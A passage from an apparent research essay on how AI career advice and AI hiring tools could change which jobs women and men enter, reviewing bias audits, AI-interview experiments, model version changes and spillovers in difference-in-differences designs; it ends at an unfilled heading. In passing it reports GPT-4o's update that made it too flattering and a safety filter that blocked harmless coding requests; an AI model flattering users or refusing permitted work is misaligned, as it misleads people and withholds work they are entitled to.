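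Employers' encouragement, like a school ban, may change women's and men's use of AI by different amounts. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the Danish paper, Humlum and Vestergaard report that employers' investments narrow demographic gaps in take-up.

For recruitment tools, a supplier's rollout schedule would be better still. Employers often buy a ranking tool because applications have surged, and the surge may itself have changed who applies. If the supplier instead adds ranking to software its clients already use, the date each client gets it may depend on which data centre holds its records. Researchers would still have to check that large clients didn't go first and that no client could ask for a delay.

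### Which applicants would a model choose?

The audit of Indian job adverts by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi shows what such a tool might do. The six models saw only an advert's title and description and had to choose between "Mr X" and "Ms X". The researchers matched each advert to an official occupation by comparing the texts. These are the results after they adjusted each model to choose women for half of the jobs:

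| Model | Index of dissimilarity | Typical pay where the model chose the woman, relative to the man |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 21% | 9% lower |
| Qwen | 21% | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% | 9% lower |
| Llama 3 | 32% | 16% higher |
| Ministral | 33% | 57% lower |
| Gemma | 38% | 48% lower |

The pay gaps are based on advertised pay, which only 36% of the adverts included. For Llama 3.1, the gap in its unadjusted choices disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state. It arose because the model chose women and men for different kinds of jobs.

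Some of the choices had little to do with gender. Ministral picked the woman 1.4% of the time with the original prompt and 99.9% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of "Mr" and "Ms". Llama 3.1 picked her 41% of the time in both orders. An employer testing a ranking tool should shuffle the applicants and see whether the ranking changes.

The index in this audit doesn't predict segregation among people who get hired, because the models were given no CVs and real applicants have already chosen which jobs to apply for. If 10 of 100 applicants for a welding job are women, a ranking that ignores gender will produce a shortlist that is about 10% female.

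An advert's wording also affected the choice. Llama 3.1 was 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if the advert asked for career-counselling skills, and single words explained about half of the variation in its choices. So an AI tool that rewrites adverts could change whom an AI screener prefers, even if the same people apply. If an employer adopts both tools at once, researchers can't use the adoption date to separate their effects.

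Other audits have found less bias in choices of occupation. For example, *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026), a small audit using invented Italian graduates, found no significant difference by gender in the job titles or industries that AI suggested, though the adjectives it used for women and men did differ. An audit this small can easily miss a difference of a few points.

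*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a working recruitment platform. It compared candidate lists produced by recruiters searching a CV database, by AI matching, and by both together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more human deliberation made them fairer. But unless the same vacancies went through all three processes, some of the difference may come from differences between the jobs.

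### What happens when AI interviews real applicants?

In the largest field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews*, 2025). Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. The jobs were all in customer service, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, so the experiment can't show whether AI interviews send women and men into different occupations. The same design could show this if it covered several occupations.

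*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the authors are affiliated with. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs had completed an AI interview, but only some of the recruiters saw the AI's report. Among candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report, 46% passed a final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The managers who held the final interviews didn't know which group a candidate came from. The difference is close to a content effect, because every candidate had done the same interview and only the information given to recruiters differed. But that information was about skills, and the study doesn't test whether it was stereotyped.

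The second experiment found an effect on which applicants stay in the hiring process. It randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job either to ordinary screening or to a process that began with a 30–40 minute AI interview. Only 25% of those invited to the interview completed it, and women were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to drop out than men with similar backgrounds. If half of the applicants are women and the average completion rate is 25%, this gap lowers women's share from 50% to about 48.6%. This 1.4-point drop occurs before anyone ranks the candidates and is seven times the 0.2-point effect of AI advice in the earlier example.

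The drop-out gap may have more to do with the extra step than with AI, because applicants in ordinary screening had no interview to complete at this stage. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the study randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to a recorded interview that AI would assess, a live online interview or no interview. Requiring the AI-assessed interview reduced the number who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. The jobs ranged from mostly male programming to mostly female content creation, so results for each job could show whether the requirement increases occupational segregation.

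In an earlier field experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci reported that more women completed their applications when AI would assess them instead of people, apparently because they expected human assessors to be biased. When the researchers showed assessors the AI's scores, the gender gap in assessments disappeared.

These findings are compatible. Adding an interview can deter women, while using an AI assessor instead of a human one attracts them. A study that records only the date when an employer "adopted AI recruitment" would mix the two effects.

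Applicants' own use of AI complicates comparisons between employers that adopt it at different times. Aka and colleagues suggest that language models are making CVs more alike and less informative. In their second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill on their CV that they couldn't demonstrate at all. If AI-written CVs make applicants harder to tell apart, stereotypes may influence screening more. Adopting AI screening would then have a different effect in 2026 than in 2022, even with the same screening model.

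### Could hiring rules provide the variation?

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Employers that use such tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. A researcher could compare the gender mix of new hires in the city with that in nearby parts of New Jersey, before and after the law.

The law covers only one city, so the comparison has the same weakness as Italy's ban. It also requires disclosure but no change in rankings, and an employer whose recruiters make the final decision may conclude that the law doesn't apply. The notice could deter some applicants, which would change the gender mix even if the tool's output stayed the same. If a supplier corrects its model because of a New York audit, its clients in New Jersey will probably get the corrected model too.

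The audits can miss sorting because they compare how often a tool selects women and men overall. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for nursing jobs, and the same numbers apply for engineering jobs. The tool selects 30 women and 20 men for nursing, and 20 women and 30 men for engineering. It has selected 50 of the 200 women and 50 of the 200 men, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 1. Yet the index of dissimilarity among those selected is 0.2. Published audits would be much more useful for studying sorting if they gave the rates for each occupation.

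The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover many recruitment tools, are less useful for now because the EU has postponed them. The delay gives researchers time to collect data on interviews before the duties apply, but employers may also change their tools early, so there may be no sharp break on the starting date. Because the duties will apply throughout the EU, the comparison employers would have to be outside it.

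### A supplier that switches clients in random order

A supplier of applicant-tracking software, which employers use to store and sort applications, could run a much better study. Suppose it has 600 clients and plans to add AI ranking for all of them. It divides them by lottery into six groups of 100 and turns on the ranking for one group every two months. Halfway through, 300 clients have the ranking and 300 are waiting. Because the dates were set by lottery, the two halves should have similar applicants, vacancies and plans.

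The main outcome is the gender mix of interviews in each occupation. With made-up figures for 1,000 interviews in each of two occupations, the results might look like this:

| | Waiting clients | Clients with AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Women among 1,000 engineering interviews | 200 | 170 |
| Women among 1,000 nursing interviews | 850 | 870 |
| Women's share of all interviews | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Index of dissimilarity | 0.65 | 0.70 |

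Women's overall share barely changes, but the ranking has made both occupations more segregated. The share of interviews going to the gender already in the majority has risen from 82.5% to 85%.

By the formula used earlier, the study would need about 3,600 interviews per group to detect that 2.5-point difference. It needs more because interviews at the same client resemble one another. A hospital, for example, mostly hires nurses. With 50 interviews per client and a similarity (ρ) of 0.05, each group needs about 12,500 interviews, or 250 clients. A sample this large is feasible because the ranking affects every applicant.

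Some clients will turn the ranking off, so the researchers should analyse each client by its lottery-assigned date. They should compare switched clients only with those still waiting, and end the comparison before the last group switches. They should also report the gender mix of applicants separately, in case people apply differently once they know that AI will rank them. The supplier could also calculate rankings for the waiting clients without showing them to anyone. The researchers could then check whom the AI would have put at the top, and whether recruiters interviewed those people without seeing the ranking.

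The lottery alone measures the overall effect of AI ranking, including any improvement in identifying skills. To get closer to the content effect, the supplier could run a second lottery among adverts at the clients that have switched. The model would receive complete applications for half of the adverts, and applications without names, pronouns or other direct signs of gender for the other half. Suppose women's share of engineering interviews is 20% without AI, 19% with AI when these signs are removed, and 17% with AI when they are included. Two points of the three-point fall then come from the model's response to these signs.

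The remaining point is harder to interpret. The model may be responding to relevant skills, or it may favour CVs that resemble those of past engineers, for example because they contain no career breaks. In the second case, past hiring would still influence new hiring, so hiding gender wouldn't remove all of the feedback loop.

Interview data also can't show which occupation an applicant enters, because a woman whom one client turns down for an engineering interview may get an engineering job elsewhere. Aka and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles after five months to see who had found a new job. Researchers could do the same here and also record occupations, to see whether the women who did not get an interview stayed in engineering.

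## Can a change of model version isolate the effect of content?

When a company replaces one version of its chatbot with another, people keep the tool but get different answers. This comes closer to isolating the effect of content than a ban or a launch, which changes whether people have AI at all. But a new version usually also differs in ability and tone, and a single version change can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of different career advice. Several version changes could, if somebody had recorded what each version recommended while it was still available.

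### Do answers about occupations change between versions?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed early on, in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, that a chatbot's answers can change a lot within months. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), one of their tests asked whether a number was prime, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it shifted by up to 60% when the June 2023 versions replaced those from March.

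Answers about job applicants have changed too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave models from 2023 to 2026 the same task of deciding whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs in the US. The gender test paired applicants with the same education and experience. GPT-3.5 called back men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the 12 newer models with results for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. An employer who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-mini would therefore have removed a bias towards men, perhaps without knowing. These gaps are averages across all the jobs, so they can't show whether a model favours women more for some occupations than for others.

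*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) does test occupations separately, by changing the names on CVs. It found gender bias in around 60% of occupations for the first LLaMA model, much less in later LLaMA models, and no clear gender bias in any version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the GPT-3.5 result above, but the tasks were different, and a gap of under 2 points is easy to miss without a sample as large as the 48,048 pairs that Gao and colleagues used for each model.

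Bias can rise as well as fall from one version to the next. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of the people that five OpenAI models invented, found that most kinds of bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It helps researchers to have some version changes that increase bias and others that reduce it.

There is less evidence on career advice itself. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues compared job suggestions from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but few people ask those models for advice. Audits of more popular assistants, such as the one by Born and colleagues, have usually tested each model once. No published audit appears to have tested every successive version of a popular chatbot with the same career questions.

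### From a change in answers to an estimate

Researchers first write a fixed set of career questions from invented pupils with different grades and interests, presenting each pupil once as female and once as male. They then send the questions to every version of every major assistant and calculate how often each version's recommendations match the stereotype (the stereotype congruence rate, B).

They then find out what share of chatbot users in each region (or school, or any other group) used each assistant before the new version came out. The earlier shares are the right ones because a popular release attracts new users, who may differ from the old ones. A region's exposure is the change in each assistant's rate, weighted by these shares:

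$$E_g = \sum_m w_{gm}\,\Delta B_m$$

Here w is the share of users in region g who use assistant m, and ΔB is the change in that assistant's rate. The last step is a regression across regions:

$$\Delta Y_g = a + \beta E_g + \varepsilon_g$$

where ΔY is the change in the outcome, such as the share of applicants who choose a field in which their own gender is the majority, a is the change common to all regions, and ε is random error. The effect of the advice is β.

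Suppose assistant A's rate rises by 5 points and no other assistant changes:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of users | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Exposure (share × 5 points) | 4 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Change in stereotypical choices | +0.5 points | +0.2 points | 0.3 points |

The estimated effect is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, meaning that stereotypical choices rise by 0.1 points for each extra point of exposure.

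Assuming an effect that large is slightly optimistic. If a fifth of applicants ask a chatbot and a third of those follow its advice, as in the earlier example, each point of exposure changes the outcome by about 0.07 points. The regions would then differ by 0.2 points, which is as hard to detect here as in any other design.

Two regions and one version change would also be weak evidence, because anything else that affected region 1 at the time would look like an effect of A's advice. Adding regions helps less than it seems to: if A is popular mainly in regions with many technology firms, for example, a wave of layoffs would affect all of them together. Adding version changes helps more, since layoffs are unlikely to coincide with every rise in B and reverse with every fall.

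The audit needs to be large. With 1,000 independent answers per version and a rate near 50%, the change in B has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so even a 5-point rise would be uncertain. With 10,000 answers per version, the standard error is 0.7 points. The questions need to cover many different pupils, because repeated answers about the same pupil will resemble one another and so aren't independent.

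B can also rise without an increase in gender bias, for example if a new version recommends fewer mixed occupations to everyone and gives women and men identical advice. Researchers should therefore also record how often each version recommends different occupations to a woman and a man with the same profile.

### A new version changes more than the advice

If only one assistant changes, no regression can separate the effect of its new advice from the effects of its other new features. Compared with a region where 20% of users have assistant A, a region where 80% do has four times the exposure to both A's new stereotypes and its better homework help.

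Two releases can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of ability if they change the advice in opposite directions. Suppose both improve A's ability by the same amount, but the first raises B by 5 points and the second lowers it by 5. Relative to other people, stereotypical choices among A's users rise by 0.5 points after the first release and fall by 0.1 points after the second. If ability has the same effect both times, that effect is the average of the two changes, +0.2. The advice accounts for the other 0.3 points in each direction, or 0.06 per point of B. Real releases won't be so symmetrical, so a study would need many of them and a measure of how much each one improved ability.

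An improvement in ability may matter less than we might fear. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 1,208 programmers through five upgrades of Claude. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on a coding benchmark, but the share of proposed code changes merged into a project within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). However, this share was already about 95% before the upgrades, and programmers nearly always approved their own changes, so it had little room to rise. The result also can't show whether better explanations would keep more pupils in a difficult subject.

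Tone can influence decisions as well. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions after talking to a chatbot. The gap between them narrowed by about 17% with GPT-4o and 25% with GPT-5.2. When the researchers made the models more inclined to agree with the user, GPT-4o narrowed the gap by only 11% and GPT-5.2 had no clear effect. A more agreeable version might therefore strengthen whatever plan a pupil already has, stereotypical or not. Questions from undecided pupils would not reveal this, so the fixed set should include some from pupils who have already chosen a career.

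Price changes are easier to account for. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) separates OpenAI's price cuts from its new models and finds that companies' ratings changed mainly after the new models. A study of careers could use the same comparison to rule out an effect of cheaper access.

Users may also change their questions when the model changes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that a new model can lead people to experiment with their wording again. The fixed questions capture only the change in the model, so researchers would need real conversations from before and after the switch to find out whether people also began asking different things.

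### What did people see, and when?

The answers people get from a chatbot often don't change on the day a new model is released. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists the release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and its arrival in ChatGPT a month later. Researchers could leave out the weeks when only some people had the new version or, better, find out from the provider when each account got it.

Some changes have no announced date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The test was repeated over 13 months, and the same dated version of GPT-4.1 showed a significantly different overall pattern of bias after a year. For example, an advantage for founders with French names seemed to disappear, though the evidence for any single change was weak. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator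 Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time.

The remedy is to repeat the audit every month, whether or not the provider has announced a change, which also shows how much the answers vary by chance. In Facchini's test, GPT-4.1's preference for female founders changed as much in five weeks as in a year, so the yearly change could be noise. By contrast, DeepSeek's preference grew from 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations when a new model replaced the old one, and was still 0.54 five weeks later.

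Monthly audits don't rule out a trend among the users themselves. If pupils who use assistant A were already becoming more interested in engineering, each new version of A could seem to have caused the increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares AI users with non-users at one company after three Claude releases, none of which had a significant effect. To check for an existing trend, it also tests a false release date in a month with no launch. An apparent effect on that date would mean that the groups were already diverging.

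Audits usually send questions to the model directly, as Facchini did, without the instructions that a company adds to its own app or the app's memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot with a pupil's gender in its memory may give different advice from one with no information about her. Researchers can ask the questions through the app, using new accounts and accounts with a prepared history. This would be slow, and no set of prepared histories could represent everyone's, so some of this error will remain.

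The shares of users, w, are rarely public. Browsing panels, which record the websites that volunteers visit, can supply rough estimates. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) drew on a panel that showed whether members used ChatGPT, Bing or Bard. But after selection for active members and regular chatbot users, the sample had 2,041 people, or about 40 per American state. The panel also covers only desktop browsing and doesn't show which version answered. School and employer licences would give more precise estimates for the people they cover.

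### Old versions disappear

Nobody can calculate the change in B if the old version is gone. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, providers had shut down two a year later, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of a shutdown, but gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor while keeping the old name.

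Researchers therefore have to save answers before they know which version change they will want to study. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions every day and every month. A similar archive of answers to career questions would be cheap, and it is the only part of this design that researchers can't add later. They could instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, but this helps only if enough people get advice from them.

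### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The most abrupt recent change of model came in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled the model for everyone until 1 July.

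The order makes a good natural experiment in one respect, because it had nothing to do with how anyone was using the model for work or careers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model, so few users can have prepared for it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), all its other models stayed available except Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model, so people who had been using Fable 5 had to change model but could stay with Claude.

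Since the model disappeared everywhere, no country can serve as a comparison group. Hua instead compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. The programmers' public code changes sometimes name the model that helped write them:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the 297 programmers' Claude-labelled changes that name Fable 5 |
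|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| 15–30 June | Withdrawn | 0.9% |
| 2–15 July | Available again | 26.9% |

During the withdrawal, 74.6% of these changes named Opus 4.8. Compliance was therefore almost perfect, unlike during Italy's ChatGPT ban.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Adjusting for how often the programmers used the model raises the estimate to 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Both intervals include zero, so a benefit is possible but unproven. The data also cover only a small part of the programmers' work. During the withdrawal, 84 of the 253 active programmers labelled any of their work as Claude's, and nobody can see what the others used.

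The return of Fable 5 is harder to interpret than its withdrawal because several other things happened around the same time. A new model, Claude Sonnet 5, came out on 30 June, and 4 July was a public holiday in the US. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic had also added a new safety filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8.

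Even the withdrawal changed less than its dates suggest. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it would remove Fable 5 from subscription plans on 23 June unless it had enough capacity, and that subscribers would then have to pay extra to use it. Many subscribers might therefore have used it less in the last week of June even without the withdrawal.

Nobody appears to have used the withdrawal to study career choices, and it would be poorly suited to that. Users had had the model for three days, so losing it mostly returned them to the advice they had been getting the week before. In Britain and the US, most people starting a degree that autumn had already applied. Habits also take longer than three weeks to change. Padilla and colleagues found that people's searching and browsing began to change only about 20 weeks after they started using a chatbot.

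The samples are also far too small. Hua's estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, even though each programmer contributed about 20 code changes in a few weeks. Detecting an effect of 0.2 points would take roughly 400 times as many people, even if each person provided as much information as a programmer did. A pupil would provide less, because a pupil applies to university only once.

How much the career advice of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differs is also unknown. If the two models recommend the same occupations, the withdrawal did not change the content of the advice, so there is no change to study. Fable 5 also passed most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so some questions about careers in those fields may have received the same answer before and after the withdrawal.

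### The GPT-4o rollback and other abrupt changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for many users, and soon reversed the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's explanation was that it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025). The update probably changed the model's tone more than its ability, so the rollback separates the effects of the two better than most releases do. But the update was brief, and the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers dates from November 2024, before the update (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Researchers who didn't save answers at the time therefore can no longer measure how the update affected career advice.

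OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in August 2025, replacing it with GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes how OpenAI brought it back for paying users after protests. A study could therefore compare free and paying users within the same country. But the two groups differ in other ways, and only some paying users went back to GPT-4o.

Studies of this change have looked at what people wrote online. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tests whether topics and mood on a forum about AI companions shifted when GPT-5 came out, but it has no comparison group. The Reddit posts in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) include complaints about both GPT-5's mistakes and its personality, which illustrates how hard it is to separate ability from tone.

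The study closest to the feedback loop is probably *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). It uses a large set of chat logs to test whether users' conversations covered a narrower range of concepts after each update to the GPT models. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The same logs could show whether people began asking about different careers, but not which careers they entered.

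Careers apps and recruitment tools that run on another company's model may offer better events to study, because they have to switch when that model is retired. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) estimates from public code on GitHub that 82% of switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date, when the software had already stopped working. Only 8% of switches were to a different provider. The provider sets the date for reasons unrelated to the app's users, but when the software breaks, they briefly lose the tool as well as the old answers.

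A national careers service could avoid the breakdown by running an open-weight model itself. Before an upgrade, it could put the same questions to both versions and check that they differ in their advice to women and men. It could then switch regions to the new version in random order, and keep the old version so that others can check the results later.

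## What if the comparison group is affected too?

If AI also affects the comparison group, a difference-in-differences estimate can be too small or too large, or have the wrong sign. This can happen even if nobody in that group uses AI, because its members still compete with AI users and read text that AI helped to write. Researchers can measure the effect of competition when somebody controls the rollout. But comparing countries can't reveal an influence that reaches all of them equally through the same models.

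The estimate is the effect on the affected region, A, minus the effect on the comparison region, B. Suppose AI lowers women's share of computing applicants in region A by 3 points:

| Effect in A | Effect in B | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −2 | Too small |
| −3 | +1 | −4 | Too large |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | Effect disappears |
| −3 | −4 | +1 | Wrong sign |

Unlike the Italians who used VPNs to get around the ChatGPT ban, people affected by a spillover may never touch the tool themselves.

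### Competition for the same places

Suppose an engineering programme has 100 places, and regions A and B each fill 20 with women and 30 with men. Biased advice leads 5 women in region A to withdraw, and 5 women from region B take their places. The number of women from A falls to 15 and the number from B rises to 25, so difference-in-differences estimates the effect as −5 − 5 = −10. The true effect on region A is −5, and the total number of women in the programme stays at 40.

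If 5 men from region B had taken the places instead, the number of women from B would have stayed at 20. The estimate would then be −5, which is correct for both region A and the programme. So the size of the error depends on who is next on the waiting list. Applications are less affected by this problem than enrolment, because only one person can take each place but anyone can apply.

A French experiment shows that displacement can cancel most of an apparent benefit. In *Do labor market policies have displacement effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied intensive job counselling for young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets. One lottery set the share of eligible people offered counselling in each market at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and another selected the people. J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, reports that after eight months those offered counselling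 were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than their neighbours who weren't. But these neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in markets without the programme. The net gain was therefore about 0.4 points, which is not statistically significant.

Displacement may also differ by gender. In preliminary results for participants who were unemployed, Crepon and colleagues found these differences in the share with a lasting job after six months:

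| Comparison | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Offered counselling, compared with neighbours not offered it | +5.1 points | +1.6 points |
| Neighbours not offered it, compared with markets without the programme | −3.9 points | +0.8 points |
| Offered counselling, compared with markets without the programme | +1.2 points | +2.4 points |

A study that compared only neighbours would conclude that counselling helped men three times as much as women. But compared with markets without the programme, women gained 2.4 points and men 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of AI advice could make the same mistake and attribute a gender difference to the advice when displacement caused it.

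### When everyone gets the same advice

The closest real example to AI careers advice is a Danish experiment with 92,098 unemployed people. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, varied what people saw on the official job site, which all of them had to visit every week. Some people got recommendations for occupations related to the ones they were looking for work in. The site chose occupations that unemployed people who had worked in those target occupations had often moved into between 2013 and 2016. The system did not use generative AI, but it based its advice on past moves between occupations.

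The recommendations raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations from 26.5% to about 27.1%. In a simple comparison, there was no clear difference in earnings after a year between people with and without the recommendations.

However, the experiment also varied the share of people who got advice across Denmark's 98 municipalities. We can use the researchers' estimates to calculate the effect on a year's earnings, compared with a place where nobody gets advice (10,000 kroner is about 7% of average earnings):

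| Share of local jobseekers who get advice | People with recommendations | People without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +16,600 kroner | +800 | +15,800 |
| 50% | +9,300 | +4,000 | +5,300 |
| 80% | +3,800 | +6,300 | −2,500 |

In the last row, the recommendations appear to reduce earnings, although both groups earn more than they would have without the programme. We shouldn't take the negative sign literally, because the calculation assumes that effects change linearly with the share treated. When Altmann and colleagues grouped places by that share, people with and without advice did about equally well where it was above 75%. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. Where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, the earnings gain was 8.5–9.5% according to the original paper, while the researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor says only that it was more than 5%.

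The pattern probably arose because people with similar goals got similar recommendations and then competed for the same jobs, which left less competition for everyone else. A popular chatbot could have the same effect if it gives similar answers to similar pupils. For example, if it steers more women towards nursing courses that are already full, some will be rejected, and the number of women who become nurses will rise by less than the number who apply.

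### Freelancers and cover letters

Competition among freelancers also changed after ChatGPT's launch. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, compared types of work on a large freelancing platform by how closely the skills required matched what language models can do. Job postings in the more exposed types fell by about 22% relative to the others, but bids fell by only 17%, so each remaining job attracted more bids. Freelancers who had mostly done exposed work also moved towards programming. Relative to less exposed freelancers, programming's share of their bids rose by about 7 percentage points if they had top ratings and by 1.4 points for the rest.

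If someone switches from exposed to unexposed work, bids fall in one group and rise in the other, so the estimate counts the move twice. Liu and colleagues call such interactions between the groups their main difficulty, and interpret their results as relative changes between types of work.

Employers can also start treating non-users differently. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether its writer got a callback fell by 52% after the tool's launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool, probably because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. People who wrote their own letters therefore benefited less from tailoring them.

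Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by an estimated 5.2%, though this result is fragile. The researchers found no change in total interviewing or hiring, so any gain probably came partly at the expense of people without access. If so, the chance of a callback would rise by less than 5.2% if everyone had the tool.

Employers also gave more weight to applicants' work history on the platform, which could make it harder to enter a new occupation. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated the same platform without the information that written applications give about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

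Comparisons of university applicants have a similar problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that 38.6% of domestic applicants and 69.3% of international ones submitted at least one AI-written essay. If an AI user loses a place because of the penalty and a non-user gets it, a comparison of the two groups counts that place twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

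### AI advice at second hand

People who don't use AI can still see its output in job adverts. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI had written or substantially changed 3–4% of LinkedIn job adverts by October 2023. The figure was just under 10% for small firms and up to 15% for small firms founded after 2015. At 4%, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen adverts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one with AI text. But they would see only two on average, so the effect on their choice of occupation was probably small in 2023.

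The share is probably much higher now, because employers readily use AI when a job site offers it. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* describes a 2023 experiment in which about 75% of the employers who were offered an AI writing tool used it, and most accepted its draft unedited. The adverts, which anyone looking for work on the site could read, became more generic, for instance asking for a background in software instead of four years' experience with particular programming languages.

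Search engines also show AI text to people who have never opened a chatbot. Aral and colleagues found Google's AI answers in 229 countries in 2025, up from seven a year earlier. Searches phrased as questions got an AI answer 60% of the time.

Friends, teachers and parents can also pass on AI advice. In the essay experiment described earlier, students wrote career plans for somebody else, and about five-sixths of the assistant's bias ended up in those plans. A pupil whose teacher uses a chatbot to prepare for a careers meeting could get biased advice without knowing that AI was involved. No study appears to have measured how common this is.

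These routes usually make an effect look smaller, as in the first row of the table above, because the comparison group gets a weaker dose of the same advice.

### The same models in every country

Countries also share the same models. Aral and colleagues report that Google had 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, and found less variety in AI answers than in ordinary search results. Countries that use different companies' models may still be exposed to similar biases. In the audit by Born and colleagues, the four models that suggested higher salaries for men came from four different companies. Most of the open models tested by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

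When countries use the same models, it is harder to study the last link of the feedback loop, in which changes in who does which job enter the training data for later models. Those later models learn from text from many countries, so a change that began in one country can affect the advice people get wherever those models are used.

Suppose two countries supply equal amounts of training text, and chatbots arrive early in country A. Their advice lowers women's share of computing entrants there by 1 point. The next model learns from both countries, where women's share has fallen by half a point on average, and its advice becomes slightly more stereotyped. By now both countries use it equally, and it lowers women's share by another 0.1 points in each:

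| | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early advice | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Later model, trained on the results | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The difference is −1.0 whether or not the loop exists. It includes the effect of the early advice but misses the further effect that came back through the training data.

If both countries had adopted chatbots at the same time and responded equally, the difference between them would be zero from the start, so finding no difference can't rule out the loop. A fall in every country wouldn't prove that the loop exists either, because worldwide news about programming jobs could have the same effect.

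Comparing model versions has a similar limit. It lets researchers estimate the effect of a change in the advice, but not the effect of a stereotype that every version shares.

### Designs that can measure spillovers

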